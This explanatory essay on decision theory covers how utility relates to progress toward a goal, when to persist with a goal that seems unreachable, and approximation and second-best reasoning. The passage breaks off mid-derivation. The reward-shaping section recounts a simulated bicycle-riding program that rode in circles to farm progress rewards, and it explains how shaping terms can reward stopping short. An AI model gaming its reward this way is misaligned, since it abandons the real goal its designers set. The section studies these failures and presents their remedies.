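# Utility, progress toward a goal, and when to keep pursuing a goal that seems unreachable

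## What is being asked when a goal seems out of reach?

In decision theory, an agent is anyone, usually a person, who can deliberate and act, and a goal is a state of affairs that the agent wants to bring about. Most goals take time, and the agent passes through states that fall short of the goal on the way. A climber at the last camp may have to choose between turning back and trying for the summit again in worse weather, and a mathematician between publishing a partial result and continuing to work towards a full proof that may not exist. Such choices raise a question about value (how good is it to get only part of the way?) and a question about persistence (when is it rational to keep trying, settle for less, or stop?). Decision theorists, economists and philosophers have each worked on parts of the problem, and most start from the notion of preference.

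### Preference, utility and a small lottery

Preferring one outcome to another means judging it more desirable. An outcome here is a description of how things turn out in every respect that matters to the agent. If an agent can compare any two outcomes on a list, and its comparisons never run in a circle, then the outcomes can be ordered from worst to best and numbered so that the preferred outcome always has the higher number. A rule that assigns such numbers is a utility function. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill understood utility as pleasure or happiness, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, decision theorists today typically treat it only as a measure of preference. Someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners assigns the higher utility to giving.

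An ordering is enough when the agent knows what each choice will lead to. When it does not, the size of the gaps between outcomes matters as well, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates how to measure them with three holidays. A traveller likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. Offer her a lottery in which she wins either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she no longer minds whether she has the lottery or a sure trip to Bangkok. Suppose that this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. Give Amsterdam the utility 0 and Cardiff the utility 1. The expected utility of the lottery is the utility of each prize multiplied by its chance, added up:

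1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4

Since she is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 too. The numbers assigned to the end points are arbitrary. With 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok would get 4, still three quarters of the way up. An outcome therefore has a utility only relative to other outcomes, and giving failure the number 0 is a convenience that does not imply failure is worthless.

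According to expected utility theory, the orthodox account of rational choice under uncertainty, an agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility. The theory rests on axioms about preference, discussed later. People often fail to follow it, but that does not settle whether they should. Another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the same form as many decisions about whether to settle for less. A walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With it, she will be dry but encumbered whatever the weather (utility 5). Without it, she will be wet if it rains (0) and dry and unencumbered if it does not (10). Taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes rank in the same order, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and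 leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it.

The two sets of numbers differ in where they put the middling outcome, which is halfway from the worst to the best in the first set and only a third of the way in the second. Leaving the umbrella gives her a 0.4 chance of the best outcome, so taking it is right whenever the middling outcome is more than 0.4 of the way up. An agent choosing between a safe partial success and a risky attempt at full success faces the same calculation, and can't do it knowing only that success is better than partial success and partial success is better than failure.

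### Goals and measures of progress

A goal-state is the outcome or set of outcomes that counts as achieving the goal. For the climber, it contains every outcome in which she reaches the top. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, examined how goals of this kind relate to preferences, because the planning programs of their time worked from goals alone. A goal only divides the possible states of the world into those that satisfy it and those that do not, so it gives an agent no basis for choosing between two plans that both reach it and, in their words, "no guidance whatever" when no plan does. An agent whose goal looks unreachable is in this second position. A utility function still helps there, because it ranks all the outcomes, including failures. The climber could fail to reach the summit by turning back in good health, turning back with frostbite or never leaving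 home, and she is unlikely to be indifferent between these outcomes.

The ranking can also place some outcomes in which the agent reaches its goal below some in which it does not. In Wellman and Doyle's example, a hungry monkey wants bananas. It may get them late, get only a few, or slip on a peel along the way, and many of the outcomes in which it has bananas are worse for it than many in which it has none. They therefore define a goal as a condition that the agent prefers to see satisfied *other things being equal*. Other things are often not equal, because reaching the goal may also have unwelcome consequences. On their account, then, achieving a goal does not guarantee an improvement in expected utility.

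An agent that always picks the plan most likely to reach its goal ignores the differences among failures. *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners* (Haddawy and Hanks, 1998) shows that such an agent is sure to maximize expected utility only if its utility function has just two values, one for every success and a lower one for every failure. If every success is worth 1 and every failure 0, a plan's expected utility equals its probability of success. This no longer holds when some failures are worth more than others. Suppose one plan has a 30% chance of success and leaves nothing of value if it fails, while another has a 25% chance and leaves something worth 0.4 if it fails. The first has an expected utility of 0.30 and the second has 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55, but the agent would still choose the first. Ordinary requests often have this structure. Haddawy and Hanks mention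 someone who asks for three books from the library and, if one is out on loan, still wants the other two.

A progress measure is a number that represents how close a state is to the goal-state in its describable features, such as metres left to climb, chapters written or tons delivered. An observer can determine it without knowing what the agent cares about, which is not true of utility. Most goals allow several measures, which may give conflicting results. For example, a climber who is a short distance from the summit can still need many hours to reach it.

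### Three claims about getting closer

"Things get better as one gets closer to the goal" can express three different claims that are easy to confuse.

One claim is that utility rises with preference. This is true by definition, since a utility function is a set of numbers chosen to follow the agent's preferences, so it implies nothing about progress. If an agent prefers the goal-state to everything else, the goal-state ranks first, but everything below it could be ranked in any order.

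A different claim is that utility rises with progress. This depends on what a particular agent values, and it can be false. Haddawy and Hanks describe a delivery of rocks to a depot where three tons are better than two but anything under two tons is useless. If progress is measured in tons, a driver who has delivered one and a half tons has made three times the progress of one who has delivered half a ton, but the depot is no better off. Utility in this example is monotonic in progress, meaning that it never falls as progress increases, but it does not rise with each step.

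The third claim, that the prospect of success rises with progress, is empirical and can be false. Suppose a climber is a hundred metres below the summit, on a ridge that ends in a wall she cannot climb. The only passable route starts six hundred metres below her. She is closer to the summit in height than a climber at the start of that route, but her chances of reaching it are worse.

The chance of reaching a goal can also rise while the value of falling short declines. Elson (2019) discusses a raffle in which a man named Rhys hopes to win a bike. He has reason to buy more tickets because each one makes winning more probable. Elson observes that cases like this tend to support the view that promoting an outcome is simply raising its probability, though other philosophers dispute that view. If there are a hundred tickets and Rhys buys sixty, his chance of winning is sixty times what it would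 be with one. But if he loses, he is worse off than if he had lost with one ticket, because sixty losing tickets are worth no more to him than one and he has paid for all sixty.

"The value of being partway" can refer to two quantities, which causes part of the confusion. The stopping value is the utility of leaving things as they are. The continuation value is the expected utility, from now on, of following the best plan that keeps pursuing the goal. The two can be very different in chess. Wellman and Doyle note that a player who cares only about winning should value an intermediate position by the probability of winning from it. A strong position therefore has a high continuation value, but if stopping means resigning, its stopping value is that of a loss. Whether utility rises with progress is a question about stopping values, while the prospect of success helps determine continuation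 value.

### What "unreachable" can mean

People who call a goal unreachable may have different obstacles in mind, because the sense of "cannot" depends on which facts the speaker holds fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) lists ten claims about what cannot be the case, each true for a different reason, and points out that a person can accept such a claim in one sense and reject it in another. For example, Caesar could have left the palace in one sense, because the doors were unlocked, but not in another, because he had promised to meet Cleopatra there.

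A goal may be *logically impossible*, meaning that no possible state of the world would satisfy it. Few people would adopt the goal of being a married bachelor, but logical impossibility can be hard to spot. For centuries, geometers tried to construct a square equal in area to a given circle using only a ruler and compass. In 1882, Ferdinand von Lindemann's work on π finally established that no such construction exists.

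Other goals are consistent but *impossible for anyone*. The laws of nature rule out travelling faster than light. Nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour either, but only because nobody has built a plane that fast, and an agent with enough time and money might take that as a reason to build one.

A goal that others can reach may still be *impossible for this agent*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a retired ski instructor who arguably still knows how to ski, and can teach it, but is no longer physically able to do it. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet has what philosophers call the general ability to serve, but she lacks the specific ability because she has no opportunity to use her skill. For her a serve is *impossible in present circumstances*, and the sensible response is to go and find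 a racquet. Which circumstances count as fixed depends on the time allowed for the goal. A reformer who cannot get a bill through the present parliament may be able to get it through a later one. She treats the present parliament as fixed if she is deciding whether to introduce the bill this week, but she need not if she is deciding whether to begin a twenty-year campaign.

Some goals are merely *very improbable*. A person can throw ten sixes in a row with a fair die, although the chance is about one in sixty million. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who throws a six was able to do so in a thin sense, but this ability does not involve control. An agent who treats such a goal as impossible is rounding a small probability down to zero. Whether this does harm depends on what is at stake.

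Finally, a goal may be *merely believed impossible*. A prisoner who wrongly thinks that someone has locked the palace doors will stay inside just as he would if they were locked. The belief may even be reasonable. "Fred cannot be the killer" normally means that the evidence rules Fred out, and someone with less evidence may be unable to rule him out. This sense matters especially in decisions about giving up, because an agent acts on its evidence that the goal is impossible, not on the impossibility itself. That evidence can mislead in either direction, and the geometers spent centuries on a construction that they wrongly thought possible.

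### How the two questions connect

The first question is whether utility has to rise as an agent gets closer to its goal, which would make the nearest state it can attain the best substitute. The second is when it is rational to keep pursuing a goal that seems unreachable in one of the senses above.

A simple case shows why the answer to one bears on the other. Let the goal-state have a utility of 1 and let the stopping value be s. The agent can make one more attempt, which costs c in utility and succeeds with probability p. If the attempt fails, the agent is back where it was, less the cost. The continuation value is then p × 1 + (1 − p) × s − c, and it is greater than s exactly when

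p × (1 − s) > c

The term 1 − s is the distance between what the agent has and what it wants, measured in utility rather than in metres or chapters. If p is zero, the left side is zero, and success is no reason for the agent to give up anything for the goal. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher asked whether the pursuit of a lost cause could itself be a reason.

Suppose that reaching the goal is worth 1, and that an attempt has a one in ten chance of success but itself lowers utility by 0.05. If an agent's present state, short of the goal, is worth 0.2, the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the agent should go on. If that state is worth 0.6, the expected gain is only 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, and the agent should stop, although the odds and the loss from trying are the same. If it were worth 0.95, even an attempt that was certain to succeed would only offset the loss from trying.

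## Must utility rise with every step toward a goal?

Whether another attempt is worthwhile depends partly on how good the agent's present state already is. For many goals, every step forward improves that state, so the agent can judge how good it is by how far it has come. But rationality does not require utility to rise with every step, and for some goals the states closest to success are the worst ones to be left in.

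### What the axioms leave open

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Here L, M and N are any lotteries.

- *Completeness*: the agent prefers L to M, prefers M to L, or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes L at least as well as M, and M at least as well as N, it likes L at least as well as N.
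- *Continuity*: if it prefers L to M and M to N, then some mixture of L and N is better than M, and some other mixture of them is worse.
- *Independence*: if it prefers L to M, it also prefers a chance p of L (and otherwise N) to the same chance of M (and otherwise N).

None of these axioms mentions a physical quantity such as tons or metres, and together they imply nothing about one. To see why, take a novelist who is planning a book in three parts. Give the states of having written none, one, two or three parts any numbers at all, say 0, 7, −2 and 40, and let her rank lotteries over these states by their expected number. Completeness and transitivity hold because numbers always form an order. Continuity holds because the expected number of a mixture moves smoothly from N's to L's as the chance of L grows, and passes M's on the way. For independence, write E(L) for the expected number of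 L. The two mixtures are then worth

p × E(L) + (1 − p) × E(N) and p × E(M) + (1 − p) × E(N)

The second term is the same in both, so the first mixture is better exactly when L is better than M.

The novelist therefore satisfies every axiom, even though she is worse off with two parts than with one, perhaps because the first part could stand alone as a novella and the first two together could not. The argument works for any other numbers, so utility may rise, stay level or fall at any step. The axioms do rule out cycles, such as preferring three parts to two, two to one, and one to three.

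In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage published another set of axioms, which derive both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. These axioms also don't require utility to rise with every step toward a goal. As restated in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000), Savage's theorem makes utility follow the agent's preferences but leaves open what those preferences are.

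Expected utility does imply one rule like "more is better". If two lotteries have the same two prizes, the agent prefers the one with the larger chance of the better prize, because p × U(better) + (1 − p) × U(worse) rises with p. But this rule applies only when the prizes stay the same, and progress often changes them, as in the raffle, where each extra ticket made losing worse.

### Conditions under which more is better

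Economists who study consumers usually add an assumption that the axioms lack. They describe what a consumer has as a bundle, which is a list of quantities such as three loaves and two litres of milk, and they assume that she prefers a bundle with more of some goods and no less of any other. This assumption is called monotonicity. It is plausible when she can throw away whatever she does not want at no cost. If using exactly j units is worth U(j), then having k units is worth

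the largest of U(0), U(1), …, U(k)

This number cannot fall as k grows, because she keeps every option she had with fewer units. Steps toward a goal often take away earlier options. For example, a surgeon halfway through an operation cannot return the patient to the state before the first incision.

Local non-satiation is a weaker assumption. It holds if, for every bundle and every distance, however small, some bundle within that distance is better. The better bundle may contain more of something or less, so a householder who wants less rubbish can satisfy the assumption as well as one who wants more bread. Economists use it to show that a consumer spends her whole budget, since with money left over she could always afford something slightly better. The assumption rules out any state that nothing nearby improves on, and a person may well see her goal as such a state once she has reached it.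 It also fails if states differ only by whole numbers of steps, because no other state is less than one step away.

A third condition, first-order stochastic dominance, compares uncertain prospects. One prospect dominates another if it offers at least as high a chance of reaching each level of some quantity, and a higher chance of reaching at least one level. Suppose two expeditions each have a 40% chance of reaching a summit. The first also has a 40% chance of stranding the climbers partway and a 20% chance of never leaving camp. For the second, both of these chances are 30%. Measured by height gained, the first dominates the second, since it is as likely to reach the top and more likely to get at least partway. Anyone whose utility never falls with height will like the first at least as much as the second. But climbers who would rather stay in camp than be stranded should choose the second.

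Expected utility theory implies that agents respect dominance when the levels are ranked by the agent's own preferences. When the levels are ranked by height, this follows only if the agent's utility never falls with height, which is the assumption in question. Dominance therefore gives no independent reason to think that progress is good.

Wellman and Doyle's "other things equal" account of goals does not rule out steps toward a goal that make things worse. It would if each step were itself a goal in this sense, but a step need not be one. Wellman and Doyle give the example of someone who prefers to wear a raincoat in the rain and prefers not to wear one otherwise. If the description of an outcome lists the raincoat and the rain separately, neither wearing the coat nor leaving it off is a goal, because the preference depends on the weather. Staying dry is a better description of what the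 person wants.

They also show that two conditions can together form a goal when neither is a goal by itself. A planning program that splits a goal into parts and works on each may therefore pursue things that are not worth having on their own. Haddawy and Hanks give a mild example, in which a truck must be both loaded and fuelled by seven in the morning. Meeting only one of these conditions is of little use, so they treat the two as interacting parts of one goal and give no credit for partial completion.

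### Four ways utility can vary with progress

Let x be a progress measure and g the level that counts as success. The simplest case is the *all-or-nothing* goal:

U(x) = 0 if x < g, and U(x) = 1 if x ≥ g

Utility never falls here, but only the step that reaches g raises it. Many cases lie between this and a steady rise. In one of Haddawy and Hanks's examples, a customer wants 100 tons of tomatoes and has no use for more. If each ton up to that limit is equally useful, the utility of x tons is min(x, 100)/100, which rises steadily and then stays level. Another delivery may be worth a lot or nothing, depending on how much has already arrived. In a different example, the goal is to have a certain block resting on a red block. Resting it on a block of another colour is worth 0.7, while having a red block with nothing on it is worth 0. Counting the requirements met would not show this difference.

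Often an agent does not know how much is enough. This leads to a second shape, the *uncertain target*. Let T be the level that will turn out to be sufficient. The utility of x is then the probability that x reaches it:

U(x) = P(T ≤ x)

Suppose a couple are saving for a house deposit, care only about getting the loan, and think the lender's minimum is equally likely to be anywhere between 40,000 and 60,000. Savings below 40,000 have a utility of 0, and savings above 60,000 have a utility of 1. In between, savings of x have a utility of (x − 40,000)/20,000. Going from 10,000 to 30,000 adds nothing, while going from 45,000 to 50,000 adds 0.25. The gain from a step equals the probability that the lender's minimum lies within it. Since a probability cannot be negative, no step can reduce utility.

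Bordley and LiCalzi prove that any agent who satisfies Savage's axioms behaves as though it were maximizing its chance of meeting some uncertain target. The proof starts from the fact that utilities can be scaled to run from 0 to 1 and never fall along the agent's preference order, which gives them the same form as the cumulative probabilities of a random quantity. Call this quantity T, and assume that it is statistically independent of the outcome X of the agent's decision. Multiplying the chance of each outcome by its utility and adding up then gives

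Σ P(X = x) × U(x) = Σ P(X = x) × P(T ≤ x) = P(T ≤ X)

The first expression is expected utility and the last is the chance that the outcome meets the target. For the traveller who was indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a 3/4 chance of meeting the target. She doesn't need to have a target in mind, and Bordley and LiCalzi consider the choice between the two descriptions a matter of convenience.

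This result does not prove that utility must rise with progress, or even that it never falls. In the theorem, an outcome "meets" the target if the agent likes it at least as well as the target. Utility therefore never falls as outcomes become more preferred, which is true of any utility function. The theorem's order matches the progress measure for the couple, who prefer more savings to less, but not for the novelist.

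The independence assumption can fail. Bordley and LiCalzi discuss an investor whose target depends on inflation. A return of 5% might be enough if prices rise by 1% but too little if they rise by 8%, so the investor cannot assign one utility to that return without knowing the state of the economy. They suggest setting a separate target for each state and weighting the chance of meeting it by the probability of that state. A progress measure can mislead in the same way if it omits a circumstance that affects how much progress is enough.

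Their treatment of targets that adapt to results is also relevant to settling for less. Suppose someone aims at T\* but, on getting x, moves the target a fraction a of the way toward x, to a × x + (1 − a) × T\*. As long as a is less than 1, x meets the new target exactly when it meets the old one, so lowering the target turns a failure into a success only if the target moves all the way to the result or beyond it. A fundraiser who wanted 100,000, raised 60,000 and then lowered the target to 80,000 has still missed it.

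In the third shape, success lies *within a band*, and an agent can overshoot. Haddawy and Hanks give the example of keeping a temperature between 65 and 75 degrees. If L and H are the lower and upper limits, then

U(x) = P(L ≤ x ≤ H)

This is a special case of a formula in Bordley and LiCalzi, in which utility is the probability that an outcome belongs to a set of acceptable ones. Suppose the lower limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 70 degrees and the upper limit anywhere from 70 to 80. Utility is 0.5 at 65 degrees, 1 at 70 and 0.5 again at 75, so it rises and then falls with temperature. But if progress is measured by how close the room is to 70 degrees, utility never falls as progress increases. Whether utility is monotonic in progress can therefore depend on how progress is measured, and sometimes a better measure removes the problem.

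No such change helps with the fourth shape, in which *partial completion is worse than none*. Let a project have n steps, let completion be worth V, and let each completed step of an unfinished project do harm h. Leaving aside the costs of the work,

U(k) = −h × k for k = 0, 1, …, n − 1, and U(n) = V

Utility falls with every step except the last. A measure that rises with utility still exists, since utility itself is one, but by that measure a project not yet started would be closer to completion than one with a single step left. It would no longer measure progress toward the goal in its describable features.

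### Goals as reference points

Psychologists have studied how people feel about falling short, which is a different matter from what rationality requires. Much of this work uses prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this account of choice, people value outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, usually what they have now. A loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases (loss aversion), and a given change matters less the further it is from the reference point (diminishing sensitivity).

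Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999), in *Goals as reference points*, argued that a goal can replace the status quo as the reference point, so that someone who falls short of it experiences a loss even if she has more than she started with. Suppose, for example, that the value at a distance d from the goal is √d above it and −2√d below it. For someone nine units short, gaining one unit raises the value from −6 to about −5.7, or by roughly 0.3. For someone one unit short, gaining that unit raises it by 2. Value rises with every step on this curve, but by very uneven amounts. Twenty-five dollars may therefore seem like more of an achievement to someone trying to save sixty dollars this week than to someone whose only goal is to save three thousand for a car.

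A large field study, *Goals as Reference Points in Marathon Running*, tested the idea on runners with target times. Their satisfaction showed both loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity around the target. It also jumped at the target, which prospect theory's value function does not predict. A runner who misses a four-hour goal by a second would therefore be noticeably less satisfied than one who just makes it. This pattern resembles a smoother curve with the step of an all-or-nothing goal added to it.

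These feelings do not always add up across goals. In four studies reported in *Multiple Goals as Reference Points*, people considered their progress in academics and fitness. Loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity held for each goal separately, but succeeding at one and failing at the other felt worse than the sum of how each outcome felt on its own.

Bordley and LiCalzi derive a similar curve without assuming anything about feelings. If the most likely target is the status quo and other targets become less likely the further they are from it, utility is S-shaped, getting steeper up to the status quo and flatter beyond it. The curve can also be steeper for losses than for gains if the distribution of possible targets is suitably skewed. An S-shaped curve could therefore come from disappointment at missing a known goal or from uncertainty about how much is enough. The second explanation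 is less plausible in the marathon study, where the runners' goals were known. In either case, a curve that fits runners' satisfaction does not show that a rational agent must value being closer to a goal.

### An unfinished bridge

The fourth shape is easiest to follow with numbers. A town wants to build a four-span bridge. Each span costs 10 to build, and the finished bridge is worth 100. An unfinished bridge carries no traffic and obstructs boats, so if the town abandons the work, each span left standing does harm of 5. The spans do no harm during construction. This example assumes for now that everyone knows all four spans can be built.

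The stopping value after k spans is −5 × k. The continuation value is the value of the finished bridge minus the cost of the remaining spans, or 100 − 10 × (4 − k). Neither value includes money already spent, because the town cannot recover it whether it stops or continues.

| Spans built | Stopping value | Continuation value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | −5 | 70 | 75 |
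| 2 | −10 | 80 | 90 |
| 3 | −15 | 90 | 105 |

Each span the town builds leaves it worse off if it stops there and better off if it goes on. If one resident says that three spans are better than two and another says that they are worse, both may be right, because the first is thinking of a bridge under construction and the second of an abandoned one. The advantage of going on grows by 45, from 60 to 105. Of that increase, 30 comes from having less left to pay and 15 from the harm that finishing would avoid.

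Suppose the riverbed under the fourth span is too soft for any foundation. The town can no longer get the 100, and building more spans would only add cost and harm, so its best choice is to stop, whether it has built none, one, two or three. While the bridge was still possible, the town preferred having three spans to two, two to one, and one to none. Once the bridge is impossible, that order reverses, and having built nothing is best. The spans themselves haven't changed, and neither have the town's preferences between a finished bridge, an abandoned one and an empty river. Three spans were valuable only because they left just one more to build. If the fourth span is merely doubtful, both the ranking and the best choice depend on the odds of completing it.

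If the town could remove spans for free, an abandoned bridge would never be worse than an empty river, and the stopping value would be 0 in every row of the table. Free disposal of this kind makes monotonicity plausible for consumers. If removing each span costs 3, removing the spans is better than leaving them, but the town still loses 3, 6 or 9, so the reversal remains, as it would at any cost above zero.

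Adding a fourth span to three is a large improvement, but adding the same span to an otherwise empty river is harmful. By Wellman and Doyle's definition, then, neither having that span nor lacking it is a goal when the description lists each span separately, but having all four is a goal.

Haddawy and Hanks assume in their model that satisfying a goal more fully is better, other things being equal. They could still represent the bridge by giving partial completion a value of zero and counting the obstruction separately, since the model has a term for effects outside the goal. Adding spans without finishing the bridge would then leave the goal's value at zero, but the obstruction would lower the town's overall utility.

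### Paying an agent for progress

A town worried that a contractor will get discouraged might offer a bonus for each span. Researchers have faced the same problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, the program may rarely reach it, so designers add smaller rewards along the way. They call this reward shaping.

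Badly chosen rewards for progress can become more attractive than the goal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. They rewarded it for progress, and it learned to ride in circles and collect the rewards repeatedly. If a scheme rewards moving closer but doesn't penalize moving away, an agent can earn more by repeating part of the journey than by finishing it.

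Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed a remedy in 1999. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might represent how close it seems to the goal. When the agent moves from one state to the next, it receives

γ × Φ(next) − Φ(now)

in addition to its ordinary reward. Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward loses weight for each step of delay. With γ = 1, the payment is simply the change in potential, so an agent pays back on the way down what it earned on the way up. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) compares the potential to a landscape laid over the states. Going round a loop in this landscape brings no net gain.

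The sum of the payments shows why this works and where it can fail. Suppose that an agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃ and then stops. Discounted to the start, its three payments are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

When they are added, γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. Mathematicians say that such a sum telescopes. For an episode of N steps, the total is

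γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's route no longer appears in the sum. The term Φ(s₀) depends only on where the agent starts, so it cannot affect which plan is best from there. The other term shrinks to zero as N grows, provided that the task never ends, γ is less than 1, and the potentials are bounded. The added rewards then leave the ranking of plans unchanged, as Ng, Harada and Russell intended.

If the task ends, γᴺΦ(s_N) remains, and it depends on where the agent stops. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which the agent chooses between two final states. The first brings no ordinary reward but has a potential of 1,000, while the second brings a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Starting from a state with a potential of 0, the agent receives a total of 1000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second. It will therefore choose the state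 with no ordinary reward whenever γ is greater than 10/99 (about 0.1), and discount factors are usually much higher.

The unfinished bridge shows how this can encourage an agent to stop near a goal it cannot reach. Suppose γ is 1 and the potential is 20 for each span built. A contractor who bears all the costs and harms, and who knows that the fourth span is impossible, still receives 20 for each of the first three. Building all three costs 30 and abandoning them does harm of 15, so the contractor gains 60 − 30 − 15 = 15. The gain would be 10 for two spans, 5 for one and 0 for none. The contractor will therefore build three useless spans, which is the worst result for the river.

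Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends. The last shaping reward is then −Φ(s), where s is the state before the end, and this takes back everything the agent gained from the rise in potential. For the contractor, stopping after three spans now triggers a repayment of 60 and leaves a loss of 45, so it is best not to begin. As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, each transition cancels the potential that the previous one added, but no transition follows the last one to cancel what it added.

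The potential must also be zero when the agent succeeds. Suppose that all four spans are possible, but the finished bridge is worth only 10 and would cost 40, so it is not worth building. If the finished state keeps its potential of 80, the contractor receives 10 + 80 − 40 = 50 for completing the bridge and will go ahead. If the final potential is zero, completing it brings the correct loss of 30.

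Grześ had earlier suggested a different fix, giving the agent no extra reward for its final move, but he notes that this does not solve the problem. The sum then stops one step sooner and leaves γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_{N−1}) − Φ(s₀), so an agent can still gain by choosing a final state whose predecessor has a high potential.

Accounts differ on how much of this was clear in 1999. Grześ writes that Ng, Harada and Russell dealt with the rewards given in goal states but did not consider the potential of those states. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits them with a guarantee for episodes that always end in a state of zero potential. According to both sources, the guarantee can fail when final states have nonzero potential. Final states include any state in which a time limit cuts an episode short. The same state can keep its usual potential in an episode that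 continues beyond it, so three spans can count as progress for a contractor who is still building but not for one who has stopped.

If the payments cancel out in the end, they can help only by giving the agent useful information earlier. The best potential for this purpose is the continuation value. In the original bridge example, where all four spans are possible, the potentials for zero to three spans are then 60, 70, 80 and 90, and the potential for any final state is zero. Each of the first three spans costs 10 and raises the potential by 10, for a net reward of 0. The last span brings 100, costs 10 and lowers the potential by 90, so its net reward is also 0. Stopping early brings a loss of 60, 75, 90 or 105, which are the differences in the table. The contractor can then see at each step whether the move was a mistake, without waiting for the bridge to be finished. A potential based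 on stopping values would instead make each of the first three spans look like a loss of 15.

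## If the goal cannot be reached, is the nearest attainable state the best?

An agent that cannot reach its goal-state must still choose among the states it can reach. It could choose the *best feasible state*, the attainable state with the highest utility. Or it could choose the attainable state that most resembles the goal-state, a policy philosophers call *approximation*. Approximation is often easier, because an agent may be able to see how similar two states are without knowing the utility of either. But it leads to the best feasible state only if utility increases with resemblance to the goal-state. The unfinished bridge, where every span except the last lowered utility, suggests that it may not.

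### Wine, pills and a pension

*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens, 2019) quotes a well-known example from the economist Amartya Sen. Someone who prefers red wine to white may prefer either to a mixture, even though a mixture is more like red wine than white wine is. *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?* (Hammerton and Patra) turns this into a decision for a host whose guests all prefer red. The host has plenty of white but not enough red for everyone. If the host blends the two, every glass will contain some red, but the guests will probably wish they had been given white.

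Another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher David Estlund, compares two prescriptions. One patient needs a rub for a sprained ankle and drops for dry eyes. If the pharmacy has run out of drops, the patient should still use the rub. A second patient needs pill A for a critical heart condition and pill B to relieve A's debilitating side effects. If one pill is out of stock, taking the other may be a bad idea. Pill A alone would leave the patient with the side effects, and pill B alone would have none to relieve. In both cases, taking one medicine is closer to the full prescription than taking none.

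In the third example, a financial adviser tells a saver to put an extra $1,000 into her retirement fund, on the understanding that the government will match it. She turns out to have only $900, so she is $100 short whatever the matching rule is. If the government matches any extra contribution up to $1,000, it will add $900 to hers, and she should contribute. If it instead makes a single payment of $1,000 to anyone who contributes at least that much, it will add nothing to her $900, and she should keep her money, since unmatched contributions are imprudent in this example.

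The second rule makes value jump at a threshold, and the heart patient's pills are valuable only in combination. But approximation may be unsafe even when value changes smoothly and more of each ingredient is better. In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a theorem about smooth cases that supports this concern.

### The theorem of second best

They started from the result that, under demanding conditions, perfectly competitive markets lead to a Pareto efficient outcome, in which nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Real economies do not meet those conditions, but it seemed sensible to get as close to them as possible, one industry at a time.

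Wiens (2015), in *Assessing Ideal Theories*, uses an economy that produces apples, bananas and coconuts to illustrate the difficulty. Apples cost $3 a pound to produce and bananas cost $1 a pound, and both sell at cost. A monopolist charges $3 each for coconuts that cost $1.50 to produce. At these prices, shoppers value one more coconut as much as one more pound of apples, although the economy could produce two coconuts for the cost of that pound. They would gain from having more coconuts and fewer apples, but the monopoly prevents this.

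If coconuts are priced above their cost, keeping the prices of apples and bananas equal to their costs may not be the best policy. Suppose people mostly buy apples when coconuts are too expensive. A small tax on apples would distort the price of apples relative to bananas, which is now correct. But it would also lead some shoppers to go back to buying coconuts, which are worth far more to them than they cost to produce. The second distortion could therefore reduce the harm done by the first.

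The general theorem does not depend on prices. Let an agent choose the values of n continuous variables, x₁ to xₙ, so as to maximize an objective F(x₁, …, xₙ) subject to a constraint G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0. Write Fᵢ for the rate at which F changes as xᵢ increases and the other variables stay fixed, and define Gᵢ in the same way. If the best point is an interior one, where each variable could still move up or down, it satisfies

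Fᵢ / Fₙ = Gᵢ / Gₙ for i = 1, …, n − 1

For small changes, the left side is how much xₙ would make up for each unit of xᵢ lost, and the right side is how much xₙ the agent has to give up for each unit of xᵢ gained. If the two sides differed, the agent could gain by exchanging a little xᵢ for xₙ, or the reverse. These equations are the first-best ratio conditions.

Now suppose that something prevents the agent from satisfying the first of them, so that

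F₁ / Fₙ = k × G₁ / Gₙ, where k is not 1

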